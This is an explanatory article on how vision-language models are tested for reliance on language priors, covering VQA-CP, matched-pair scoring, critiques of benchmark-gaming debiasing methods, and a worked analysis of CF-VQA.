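# Testing vision-language models with counterfactual, negative and misleading inputs

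## What the tests change, and how they are scored

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of giving a short answer to a question about an image, such as "How many bikes are there?" or "Is this man crying?" Most VQA systems today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of numerical vectors, and a large language model generates the answer from those vectors and the question. Blind and partially sighted people can use such systems to find out what is around them, and the big commercial chatbots now accept images.

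A model can often answer correctly without using the image, because bananas are usually yellow and dogs usually have four legs. Over the past decade, researchers have built tests to catch this. Most take an ordinary picture and question and change something so that a guess from common knowledge is wrong.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built the first large dataset of free-form questions about images. They took 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes, paid online workers to write three questions about each, and collected ten answers to every question from other workers. A model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of those ten people who gave the same answer, so matching three people is enough for full credit. To make the questions depend on the picture, the researchers told the question writers to imagine a smart robot and stump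 it with a question that any human looking at the scene could answer.

Models that received only the question still scored between 48% and just over 50%. The best model that also received the image scored 57.75%, about seven points more than the best question-only model. People scored 40.81% without the image and 83.30% with it. The models did better than people without the image, presumably because they had trained on hundreds of thousands of the dataset's own questions and had learned which answers went with which opening words.

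In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how often a guess based only on a question's first words was right. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a ..." scored 87%. (Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, round the tennis and "yes" figures to about 40% and 90%.) "Yes" was usually right because the question writers were looking at the picture as they wrote, and they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless it was there.

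Balancing the "yes" and "no" answers across the whole dataset would not fix this, because a question's opening words could still give the answer away. Questions that began "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and those that began "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. The answer to the same question has to vary, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second, similar photograph for each question that made a different answer correct. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer for both photographs and must get at least one wrong.

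### The vocabulary, with a green banana

A model shown a photograph of a green banana and asked "What colour is it?" should answer "green", but it might answer "yellow".

"Yellow" is the language prior, the answer a model favours from the question or common knowledge alone. Given an image v and a question q, a VQA model should pick the answer a with the highest probability p(a | v, q). A model relying on its prior picks the answer with the highest p(a | q) instead. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) identifies the prior-favoured answer by scoring the candidate answers on the text alone and taking the top one. This works for "What colour is the banana?", but "What colour is it?" doesn't name the fruit, so the model would have to recognise a banana in the image and then fill in its usual colour.

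Models in 2015 learned the prior from their training questions. Current models also inherit one from their language model, since text alone is enough to learn that chickens have two legs, as Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. *CounterCount* (2026) gives the same explanation. Niu and colleagues divide the prior into a good part, which narrows the candidate answers to colours when a question starts with "what colour", and a bad part, which ties bananas to yellow.

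The association between bananas and yellow is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The right answer depends on the colour of the banana in the picture.

A counterfactual image is one that someone has altered so that the correct answer differs from the familiar one. A picture of a banana that an editor has recoloured green is counterfactual, while an unedited photograph of an unripe banana is only uncommon. Uncommon photographs can still be hard to find. When Goyal and colleagues gave workers 24 similar photographs to choose from, the workers tended to get stuck on requests such as finding a banana that was not yellow.

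A negative example is a test item whose correct response is "no", "not there" or "the question has no answer". "Is the banana yellow?" is a negative example when the banana is green, and it is most useful when paired with a positive example, the same question about a yellow banana. If the image shows only apples, "What colour is the banana?" rests on a false premise, an assumption that the image contradicts.

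An adversarial item is one that a tester chooses or writes because a model gets it wrong. The green banana becomes adversarial only when a tester selects it this way, for example by trying a hundred fruit pictures on a model and keeping the ones it fails. The smart-robot instruction of 2015 was a step in this direction, but the writers had to imagine the robot, and no real model answered their questions.

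The banana is a teaching example, and recent models mostly get such pictures right. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects and asked three open models questions like "What color is this strawberry?" The models scored 82–84% on the recoloured objects, compared with 82–87% on the true colours, and their errors were typically between similar hues, such as gold and orange. Recolouring had a larger effect on questions about an object's usual colour. Asked "What color are most strawberries?" beside a blue one, the models often answered with the colour in the picture, and accuracy on such questions fell from 84–87% to 38–47%. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) relies on the same contrast, using "here" in one question and "usually" in the other. One or two words determine which answer is correct, so a loosely worded question can cause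 a sensible answer to be marked wrong.

### Three things called "Counterfactual VQA"

Niu and colleagues use the phrase for a method, CF-VQA. The counterfactual here is what the model would have answered if it had received the question but not the picture. The method subtracts the direct effect of the question from the model's answer scores, without changing the picture or the question.

*What If the TV Was Off?* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) introduces C-VQA, a dataset that puts the hypothetical in the question. For example, one question is how many cats there would be if the TV was off, when one of the cats is on the screen. The picture is again unaltered, but the model has to work out what is in it and then reason about a change to it.

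People also use the phrase loosely for tests in which a model answers a plain question about an image altered to show something odd. Vo and colleagues show a model a picture of a three-legged chicken and ask how many legs the animal has. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 300 altered images with 300 ordinary counterparts.

Published papers sometimes confuse these meanings of "counterfactual". Zhang and colleagues describe CF-VQA as a benchmark with yellow bananas in the training set and green ones in the test set. That description fits VQA-CP, a dataset on which Niu and colleagues tested their method, CF-VQA. Chen and colleagues use the name "Counterfactual VQA" for a 2020 training technique that creates extra samples to weaken language priors. A reader who sees "counterfactual" in a title therefore has to check whether the model's input, the question or the picture departs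 from the facts.

### What a tester can change

| What changes | With the banana | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The answer distribution | Bananas are mostly yellow in the training set and mostly green in the test set | "green" |
| The question | "What colour would it be if someone painted it blue?" | "blue" |
| The image | An editor turns a yellow banana green | "green" |
| The presence of evidence | The banana disappears and the question stays | "there is no banana" |
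| The text beside the image | A caption next to the green banana reads "a ripe yellow banana" | "green" |

The first row is an out-of-distribution test. Its individual items are ordinary, unlike those in the other rows, but the test set deliberately pairs questions with answers differently than the training set does. In *Robust Visual Question Answering*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of VQA-CP, where the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. To build such a split, a tester has to know what the model trained on. That is hardly possible for a model trained on a large part of the internet, which is one reason later work mostly alters individual items.

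Changing one thing at a time makes a model's errors easier to trace. Vo and colleagues criticize earlier tests for pairing an odd picture with a leading question, such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" beside a picture where the cat is smaller. If the model answers "yes", the error could come from either the picture or the wording. Their own questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", so the wording doesn't suggest an answer.

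### Scoring matched pairs

Suppose a test has 100 matched pairs, each made of an original item and an altered one, and a model gets 90 originals and 40 altered items right. Its mean accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%, which doesn't show that the model does well on familiar pictures and badly on unfamiliar ones. The drop, accuracy on originals minus accuracy on altered items, is 50 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also divide the drop by the accuracy on originals to get the share of the model's normal performance that is lost when the items are altered, which here is 50/90, or 56%.

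Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both members correctly. If a model answers 90 of 100 originals and 40 of their 100 altered versions correctly, its pair accuracy is between 30% and 40%. The upper limit is 40% because the model is right on only 40 altered items. The lower limit is 30% because the model missed ten originals, so at most ten of those 40 correct answers can belong to pairs whose original it missed. Calculating the exact figure requires the answers to each item. Pair accuracy can be much lower than accuracy on single questions. One model that Goyal and colleagues tested, trained on the original unbalanced data, scored 50.31% on the balanced questions taken singly, but it got both photographs right in only 13.5% of pairs. It gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs.

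Pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right, is also a simple way to keep a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer. On yes/no pairs where "yes" is right for one member and "no" for the other, a model that always says "yes" scores 50% on plain accuracy and 0% on pair accuracy. A model that answers by coin toss averages 50% on plain accuracy and 25% on pair accuracy.

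None of these figures shows what the wrong answers were. Suppose 50 of the model's 60 errors on altered items give the familiar answer, such as "yellow" for the green banana. The prior-answer rate, the share of all responses to altered items that give the familiar but wrong answer, is then 50/100, or 50%. Vo and colleagues report a figure of this kind, the "bias rate", which averages 75.70% across the five models they tested. Chen and colleagues divide by the errors alone, so the model in this example would get 50/60, or 83%.

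Models can rank differently depending on whether familiar answers are counted as a share of errors or of all responses. In the multiple-choice part of Chen and colleagues' test, the familiar answer made up 86% of kimi-k2.5's errors on altered images and 79% of gpt-5.4-mini's. But gpt-5.4-mini made more errors, so the familiar answer made up a larger share of all its responses, about 37% against 30% for kimi-k2.5. The share of errors should also be compared with chance. Each question has four options, so a model that picked at random among the three wrong ones would choose the familiar answer a third of the time.

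A small drop in accuracy from ordinary to altered images does not always mean that a model performs well. On Chen and colleagues' yes/no questions, gemini-3.1-pro-preview scored 87.67% on ordinary images, the lowest of the eight models, and 90.33% on altered ones, a drop of −2.67 points. They suggest that a cautious model may say "no" too readily to a question such as "Does the mouth have 2 rows of teeth and not 3 rows?" That habit lowers its score on the ordinary picture and raises it on the altered one, where "no" is correct.

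The question format also affects the size of the drop. When Chen and colleagues moved from yes/no questions to multiple choice, with the familiar answer among the options, the average drop on the same images grew from 16.39 to 25.20 points. Drops from tests with different formats are therefore not directly comparable.

Tests that leave the image unchanged and add misleading text also need a flip rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the text is added. The model above answered 90 originals correctly. If it gets 27 of those wrong when a false caption is added, its flip rate is 27/90, or 30%. The ten originals it missed are excluded because those answers were already wrong.

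## A test with shifted answers, and how methods learned to game it

The first widely used test for language priors changed which answers were common without altering any pictures or questions. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the test by re-sorting existing datasets and called it VQA-CP, for "changing priors". Researchers competed on it for years, but a 2020 critique showed that a program that guessed could achieve much of their apparent progress. The test is obsolete now that models train on much of the internet.

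### Two similar pictures for every question

Unless stated otherwise, VQA-CP below refers to its better-known version, which re-sorts VQA v2, the balanced dataset with two photographs per question. To find the second photograph, Goyal and colleagues ran the pictures through VGGNet, an image-recognition network, and compared the values in its next-to-last layer. The 24 photographs with values closest to the first photograph's became the candidates. A worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", for example, the picture had to include a woman. Ten other workers answered the question about the chosen picture.

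This didn't always work. Workers chose "not possible" for 22% of the questions, about 135,000. For about 9% of the questions, the ten new answers were the same as the old ones, because the person who picked the picture made a mistake or saw it differently from the people who answered.

Balancing weakened the language prior but did not remove it. When Goyal and colleagues tested a question-only model on balanced questions, its accuracy fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and training on balanced questions raised it to 43.01%. A question-only model still scored 67.01% on the yes/no questions of the official test set, presumably in part because some questions had no second picture. Balanced training raised pair accuracy only from 13.5% to 17.7% for the one model they checked.

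The paired photographs also allowed another test, in which a model receives a picture, a question, the answer and the 24 similar pictures, and must identify which of the 24 the worker chose. Goyal and colleagues proposed this task, and *On the Flip Side* (Grand, Kim and colleagues, 2018) developed it under the name VQA-CX. The main score is how often the worker's choice is among the model's top five, which random ranking achieves about 21% of the time.

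An ordinary VQA model can attempt this directly. It answers the question for each of the 24 pictures, then ranks highest the pictures for which it gives the original answer the lowest probability. A model called MUTAN scored 22.06% this way, barely better than chance. Ranking the pictures by visual similarity, without using the question, scored 44.48%. Grand and colleagues then trained a separate network on the task, feeding it image features, the question, the answer and MUTAN's outputs, and it reached 54.87%. When they replaced the trained MUTAN with one that had random weights, the score dropped by only 2.39 points, to 52.48%, so what MUTAN had learned from answering questions added little.

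They took this as a reason to doubt that models that do well on VQA can tell similar pictures apart. The doubt is fair, but the experiment is rough. Because of memory limits, they used a simplified MUTAN that scored 47.70% on ordinary VQA, compared with 58.16% for the published version. The test also accepts only one picture per question. If the question is how many windows a house has, most of the 24 candidates would do, but a model gets credit only for choosing the one the worker picked. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell how far 22% falls below what a perfect answerer would score.

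### How VQA-CP re-sorts the questions

In VQA v2 the training and test questions have similar answer frequencies, so a prior learned in training still helps in the test. VQA-CP breaks that link in four steps:

1. Merge the training and validation questions of VQA v2. (The answers to its official test questions are not public.)
2. Sort the questions into 65 types by their first few words, such as "What color is the" or "Is there a".
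3. Within each type, group the questions by their agreed answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" goes together with "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white". The same question about a black dog goes into another group.
4. Send each group whole to either the training side or the test side.

Agrawal and colleagues used a greedy procedure for the last step, although Teney and other later writers describe it as random. They assigned a group to the test set and identified the words in its question type and answer that were still missing from the training set. They then added the unassigned group with the most missing words to the training set. They repeated this until the test set held about a third of the data, and put the remaining groups in the training set. The resulting dataset has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Of the content words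 in the test questions, 99% also occur in training, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain much of a model's failure.

An invented example shows what this does to yes/no questions. Take two question types, each with one group of 100 questions whose agreed answer is "yes" and another group of 100 whose agreed answer is "no". Ten people answer every question, and 5% of the individual answers go against the majority. The greedy procedure might sort the individual answers like this:

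| Question type | "Yes" in training | "No" in training | "Yes" in test | "No" in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a ..." | 50 | 950 | 950 | 50 |
| "Is this a ..." | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 |

A model that has learned to answer "no" to "Is there a ..." now gets almost every such question wrong. But anyone who knows how the split works can look at the training counts, answer "yes", and be right about 95% of the time without looking at the image. Questions with many possible answers are harder to exploit. "White" and "black" are common answers to "What color" in training and "red" is the most common in the test, but ruling out white still leaves many colours.

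(An earlier re-split of the original VQA dataset had the name C-VQA. It tested new combinations of familiar concepts, left the answer frequencies almost unchanged, and has nothing to do with the later dataset of hypothetical questions.)

Every model that Agrawal and colleagues tried did much worse on the new split. A question-only model went from 43.01% on VQA v2 to 15.95% on VQA-CP. MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA competition, went from 59.71% to 36.33%, and its score on yes/no questions fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The models were clearly relying on how often each answer appeared in the training data.

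MCB still scored 20 points more than the question-only model on the shifted test, so it was making some use of the picture. When a model with imperfect vision can't make something out, guessing the usual answer is reasonable, but VQA-CP is built so that this almost never helps.

### Three ways around the test

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods that they said fixed the problem, and scores on VQA-CP had risen steadily. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) examined eleven of these methods in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* and concluded that most of the field was gaming the benchmark, mostly unintentionally.

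Their first complaint was that methods relied on knowing how the split was made. A typical method trained a second network that received only the question, and used it to push the main model away from answers the question alone would suggest. In VQA-CP, moving away from the training prior usually leads to the right answer, so the push helps whether or not the model makes better use of the picture. One method even used the dataset's question-type labels, which had defined the split. Many of these methods would need considerable rework for a dataset whose spurious correlations came from another source, such as the objects in the pictures.

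The benchmark also has no validation set, the separate questions researchers normally use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. Almost everyone used the test set for this. An out-of-distribution test is supposed to represent conditions that nobody knows in advance, and tuning on it reveals them. A method tuned this way can adapt to the reversal even if its designer never thought about it.

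The remaining problem, which is harder to spot, is how researchers checked that a method still works on ordinary questions. They trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and reported its score. But "yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2, so a method that works by reversing lopsided answer frequencies has little to reverse there. The copy can therefore do well on ordinary questions when the original may not.

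Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions and scored the same trained model on those and on the shifted test. They then built a set of deliberately silly baselines:

- **Random answers** finds the question's type and draws an answer at random, in proportion to how often each answer occurred for that type in training.
- **Inverted random answers** does the same with the reciprocals of the counts, so the rarer an answer was in training, the likelier it is to be drawn. In the invented example, counts of 50 "yes" and 950 "no" become a 95% chance of "yes".
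- **Top answer masked** takes a standard trained model, throws away its favourite answer and gives the second choice.

The fourth, a random-image regulariser, is closer to the published methods. During training, each question appears once with its own picture and once with a picture borrowed from another question. On the borrowed picture, the model pays a penalty equal to the probability it gives to the answer that was correct for the original. If *v* is the right picture, *v′* the borrowed one, *a* the correct answer and *L* the usual training loss, the model minimises

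L(f(q, v), a) + λ · p(a | q, v′)

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Asked about the colour of a banana beside a picture of a street, the model learns not to answer "yellow".

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Plain model" is BUTD, the standard trained model that the masked and regularised versions start from. Learned-Mixin+H had the best overall score among the published methods compared.

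| Method | Held-out training questions | Shifted test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Retrained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned-Mixin+H | not reported | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 56.35 |
| Random answers | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
| Inverted random answers | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| Plain model | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
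| Top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
| Random-image, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.22 |
| Random-image, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions without looking at a single picture. It reads only the first few words of the question. (Its number guesses came from just three answers, 1, 2 and 3, because the researchers had dropped the rare ones.)

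The last row has the most damaging result. With λ at 12, the random-image regulariser scored 16.55 points above the plain model overall, better than any published method in the comparison. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose 41 points, and number questions, where it rose 29. On the other questions, where guessing rarely works, accuracy rose a quarter of a point. Accuracy on questions held out from the training set fell by more than ten points, but the usual check, retraining on VQA v2, showed a loss of less than three.

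A simple classifier can tell the three kinds of question apart more than 99% of the time. Teney and colleagues point out that a system could therefore use inverted guessing for yes/no and number questions and its trained model for the rest. The scores in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no and 15% are number questions, so this hybrid would score about 56% if the plain model answered the rest. That would be the highest score in the table, although the hybrid would be no better at interpreting images than the plain model.

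So a high overall score on VQA-CP is good evidence that a model doesn't follow the training frequencies for each question type, but poor evidence that it uses the image. The score on "other" questions is better evidence of that, because neither kind of random guessing got above 3% on them.

Gains on those questions were modest. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on "other" questions alone, the best setting of the random-image regulariser raised the shifted-test score from 45.96% to 47.95% but lowered the score on held-out questions by 2.25 points. Unshuffling, a method by three of the same researchers, raised the shifted-test score more, from 43.33% to 48.06%, with a drop of only 0.76 points on held-out questions. They admit that even this method scores highest on the shifted test when it is given the question types that defined the split.

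The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, liked it. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2020), one wrote that apart from missing significance tests, its only weakness was being "a couple of years late". The published table still has no error bars. Their absence hardly matters for a 40-point jump on yes/no questions, but it does matter for gains of one or two points on other questions.

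### What changed afterwards

Teney and colleagues still supported using VQA-CP, but they asked researchers to score the same model on both held-out training questions and the shifted test, to concentrate on "other" questions, and to check where an improvement comes from. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan had already shown why that last check is needed. Two methods that trained models to attend to the parts of a picture people considered relevant had done well on VQA-CP, but they found that making the model attend to random parts worked at least as well.

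They recommended that future datasets include several kinds and strengths of shift instead of one, as well as items with an altered picture or question to test whether the model's answer changes too.

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, a test built from GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs. It leaves GQA's training set unchanged, puts similar questions into groups, such as those about the colour of roses, and selects the groups with lopsided answers. An answer counts as rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. The same trained model gets one score for common answers and another for rare ones. There is also no artificial reversal of answer frequencies for a method to exploit, because the training frequencies are the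 natural ones and a rare answer is simply an uncommon one, such as a colour that most roses don't have.

Comparing accuracy on rare and common answers shows differences that don't appear in overall accuracy. Kervadec and colleagues trained the same model on GQA's balanced questions and on its full set. The overall scores differed by 1.4% in relative terms, but the scores on rare answers differed by 7.7%, and by 25.7% under the strictest definition of "rare".

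GQA-OOD also supplies a validation set with the same kind of shift as the test set. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, object that in real use nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar conditions beforehand. They would choose models using only ordinary data. This stricter rule seems right, since the purpose of such a test is to measure how models handle an unknown shift.

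Si and colleagues built their own benchmark, VQA-VS, with nine shifted test sets, each aimed at a different shortcut. One shortcut relies on the question's opening words, as in VQA-CP. Others rely on a keyword, an object in the picture, or a combination. For example, "tennis" is the safe guess when the question asks "what sport" and the picture shows a racket. Si and colleagues ran Learned-Mixin+H on all nine test sets and found that it improved on its base model in only a few, so its success on VQA-CP was largely limited to one shortcut.

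Habits in the wider field changed more slowly. Si and colleagues reported in 2022 that researchers still used the test set to choose models for nearly all methods. A year later, the survey by Ma and colleagues listed the missing validation set among VQA-CP's limitations, but its main comparison table still averaged each method's VQA-CP test score with its VQA v2 score. The table includes CF-VQA, which subtracts the question's direct effect, and the random-image regulariser, which is entered as a debiasing method with its λ = 12 scores of 55.37 and 57.24. The regulariser's average is higher than that of Learned-Mixin+H.

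## CF-VQA: subtracting what the question alone suggests

CF-VQA was one of the methods tested on VQA-CP. Niu and colleagues leave the training data unbalanced and let the model learn the language prior. They subtract what the question alone suggests only at test time.

### The causal graph

The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X affects Y. The graph has four nodes: the question Q, the image V, the answer A, and K, the knowledge the model gets by combining question and image. Arrows run from Q and V to K, and from K to A. A good answer comes through K, because the model has to find the banana the question asks about and identify its colour. An arrow directly from Q to A represents the language prior, and one directly from V to A represents answers that the image suggests regardless of the question.

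To remove the prior, Niu and colleagues ask what the model would answer if it had received the question but had not seen the image or formed any combined knowledge K. Nobody can observe this counterfactual case directly because K depends on the question, so the question would have to be present for the direct arrow to A and absent for the arrow to K.

Write Z(q, v, k) for the score of one candidate answer when the model has everything, and mark a missing input with an asterisk. Causal analysis then defines three quantities:

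- **Total effect:** TE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*), the difference that the question and image make together.
- **Natural direct effect:** NDE = Z(q, v\*, k\*) − Z(q\*, v\*, k\*), the difference that the question makes through its direct arrow alone.
- **Total indirect effect:** TIE = TE − NDE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v\*, k\*), which is what remains.

The score with nothing present cancels out, so the method needs only two scores per answer. An ordinary VQA model picks the answer with the highest Z(q, v, k), and CF-VQA picks the one with the highest total indirect effect.

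### Three branches and a constant

Three networks supply the scores. A question-only branch gives each candidate answer a score z_q, an image-only branch gives it z_v, and an ordinary VQA model that receives both gives it z_k. In the version that scores best on VQA-CP, called SUM, the fused score is

h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

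A network can't run on a missing input, so Niu and colleagues assume that a model with nothing to go on would guess every answer with equal probability. They replace each missing branch's score with a constant c, the same for all answers. The final score is then

TIE = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c).

Training minimises four losses together. Three are cross-entropy losses, one each on the fused score, z_q and z_v, and they are low when the correct answer gets a high probability. The loss on z_q trains the question branch to predict the answer from the question alone, so that branch learns the prior. The fourth loss adjusts only c. It is the average of −p(a) log p\*(a) over all answers, where p(a) is the probability of answer a according to the full scores and p\*(a) is its probability according to the question-only scores. Minimising this loss sets c so that the two distributions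 are about equally sharp.

CF-VQA's accuracy depends heavily on using the same constant for every answer. With S-MRL as the base model, the uniform constant gave 55.05% accuracy on VQA-CP. When the constants followed the answer frequencies of the training set, accuracy was 38.06%, slightly below the 38.46% of S-MRL without correction. When training could freely set a separate constant for each answer, accuracy dropped to 27.52%. Niu and colleagues suggest that the uniform guess is a "safe" estimate of what the question contributes, but they don't test that explanation further.

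### The green banana, worked through

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a green banana and asked "What colour is the banana?" In this example, c = 0 and the image-only branch scores every answer 0. The other scores are invented.

| Answer | z_q | z_k | Full score | Question-only score | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| green | 0 | 3 | −0.05 | −0.69 | 0.64 |
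| tennis | −4 | −2 | −6.00 | −4.02 | −1.98 |

Before the subtraction, "yellow" narrowly leads because the question branch favours it so strongly. Afterwards "green" wins easily, and "tennis" stays last.

"Tennis" stays last only because the combined branch also scores it low. If that branch had scored it 1 instead of −2, "tennis" would have had a final score of 0.97 and ranked above "green". The subtraction favors answers that are unlikely given the question, even when they are unlikely because they make no sense.

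The constant c controls how strongly the method subtracts. At c = 5 the question-only scores are all close to zero, so "yellow" wins again. *Supplementary Materials for "Counterfactual VQA"* (2021) argues that a very low c fails too, because every question-only score approaches minus infinity and one constant can replace them all. That would be true if a computer rounded them all to the same minimum value. In exact arithmetic, the scores stay as far apart as the question branch put them, and the subtraction becomes stronger. At c = −5 the example gives 6.98 for "yellow", 9.95 for "green" and 8.00 for "tennis", so "yellow" now ranks below an answer that isn't a colour.

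### RUBi and Learned-Mixin

CF-VQA builds on two methods from 2019 that also trained a question-only branch. In RUBi, by Cadene and colleagues, training multiplies the combined score z_k by a mask σ(z_q) from the question branch, giving z_k · σ(z_q). When the question already points to the right answer, the mask raises that answer's score relative to the others, so the combined branch has less to learn from that example. Learned-Mixin, by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, adds the scores instead, as log σ(z_k) + g · log σ(z_q), where the model learns a weight g for each example. Both methods discard the question branch before testing and answer with z_k alone.

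Niu and colleagues show that this amounts to using a different causal quantity, the natural indirect effect, which measures what K contributes when the question's direct arrow is blocked. They object that blocking this arrow also discards useful context, such as the fact that "yes" doesn't answer a question that asks "large or small?"

The CF-VQA fix for RUBi changes a few lines of code and adds one learned number, c, so that the test score becomes (z_k − c) · σ(z_q). Asked "Is this area large or small?", RUBi gave "old" 36.3% and "yes" 32.8%, while the fixed version gave "small" 94.6%. On VQA-CP, the fix raised RUBi's accuracy with S-MRL from 47.11% to 54.69%. It also made some answers worse. RUBi identified round green things as peas with 97.3% confidence, but the fixed version preferred "vegetables". For a picture of buildings, the fix changed "church" to "houses".

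The fix was less successful for Learned-Mixin. In an earlier version of the paper, Niu and colleagues reported that the right constant could add more than eight points on VQA-CP, but training with their loss didn't produce that constant. The published supplement omits this experiment.

### Results on the shifted test

The main results use UpDn, the base model that Teney and colleagues called BUTD. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Combined branch only" means training with SUM but answering with z_k, as RUBi would. "Harmonic" is a version of CF-VQA that multiplies the branches' scores instead of adding them.

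| Method | Shifted test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Retrained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, as published | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn, as reproduced | 37.69 | 43.17 | 12.53 | 41.72 | not reported |
| Combined branch only | 47.29 | 72.26 | 12.54 | 43.74 | not reported |
| CF-VQA, SUM | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |
| CF-VQA, harmonic | 49.74 | 74.81 | 18.46 | 45.19 | 63.73 |

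The CF-VQA figures are averages over five training runs. The overall SUM score varied by about 0.1 points between runs, so chance doesn't explain the gain. Methods that add altered training examples, such as CSS and Mutant, scored higher than CF-VQA, but Niu and colleagues leave them out of the comparison because these methods change the training frequencies that the test is meant to keep lopsided.

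The overall gain over the published base model comes entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy more than doubled. Accuracy rose by about one point on number questions and fell by about one on other questions, although it rose by about three on other questions when compared with the weaker reproduced base. The subtraction itself (the difference between the "combined branch only" and SUM rows) added 18.89 points on yes/no questions, 0.49 on number questions and 1.23 on other questions.

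The image-only branch hardly mattered. Without it, UpDn still scored 53.55%, and S-MRL scored 54.52% instead of 55.05%.

### Debiasing or inversion?

Inverted guessing also does well on yes/no questions, so the jump to 91% needs a closer look.

Niu and colleagues defend the method with its results on VQA v2, where CF-VQA with UpDn scored 63.54%, compared with 63.48% for the base model. Learned-Mixin+H, which adds an entropy penalty to Learned-Mixin, lost about seven points on the same test. In the earlier version of the paper, they wrote that CF-VQA "does not over-correct language bias", but in the published version they claim only that it is more robust than Learned-Mixin+H. But with S-MRL, the base model behind the 55.05% headline result, CF-VQA lowered VQA v2 accuracy from 63.10% to 60.94%.

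This defence has the weakness that Teney and colleagues identified in earlier work. The VQA v2 score comes from a second copy of the model trained on balanced questions, so the question branch has much less of a prior to learn and the subtraction has much less to reverse. Niu and colleagues also note on their code page that VQA-CP v2 has no separate test set, so they evaluate on the validation split.

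Niu and colleagues also report the stricter check, on held-out VQA-CP training questions, in the supplement. A model that relied on the picture should do about equally well on the held-out questions and the shifted test, which differ mainly in which answers are common. A model that favors answers common in training should do better on the held-out questions, and one biased against those answers should do better on the shifted test.

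| Method | Yes/no, held-out training questions | Yes/no, shifted test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 12 | 64.22 | 83.89 | +19.67 |
| CF-VQA, SUM, UpDn | 66.32 | 91.15 | +24.83 |
| CF-VQA, SUM, S-MRL | 66.24 | 90.61 | +24.37 |
| CF-VQA, harmonic, UpDn | 79.09 | 74.81 | −4.28 |
| CF-VQA, harmonic, S-MRL | 75.76 | 77.80 | +2.04 |

(The supplement gives the overall shifted-test score of the UpDn SUM version as 51.27% instead of 53.55%. It appears to have swapped two rows in that column, and the S-MRL version, which isn't affected, shows the same pattern.)

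The SUM version does about 25 points better where the training frequencies are reversed than where they hold. This gap is larger than that of the random-image regulariser, which Teney and colleagues built to show how misleading VQA-CP scores could be. Easier questions in the shifted test can't explain much of the gap, because the harmonic version answered questions from the same two sets and had almost none. So the SUM version seems to overcorrect, pushing the model towards answers that were rare in training. Niu and colleagues instead compare these figures with those of other debiasing methods and conclude that CF-VQA is robust.

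The formula shows how this can happen. Since log σ is never above zero, an answer's final score under SUM can't exceed −log σ(z_q + 2c). With c = 0, that ceiling is 0.05 for "yellow" and 0.69 for "green". Suppose the banana is yellow, and the combined branch gives "yellow" a score of 10 and "green" a score of 0.2. "Yellow" reaches its ceiling of 0.05, but "green" gets 0.10 and wins. A trained model may rarely produce scores like these, but no evidence from the picture could raise the final score for "yellow" above 0.05.

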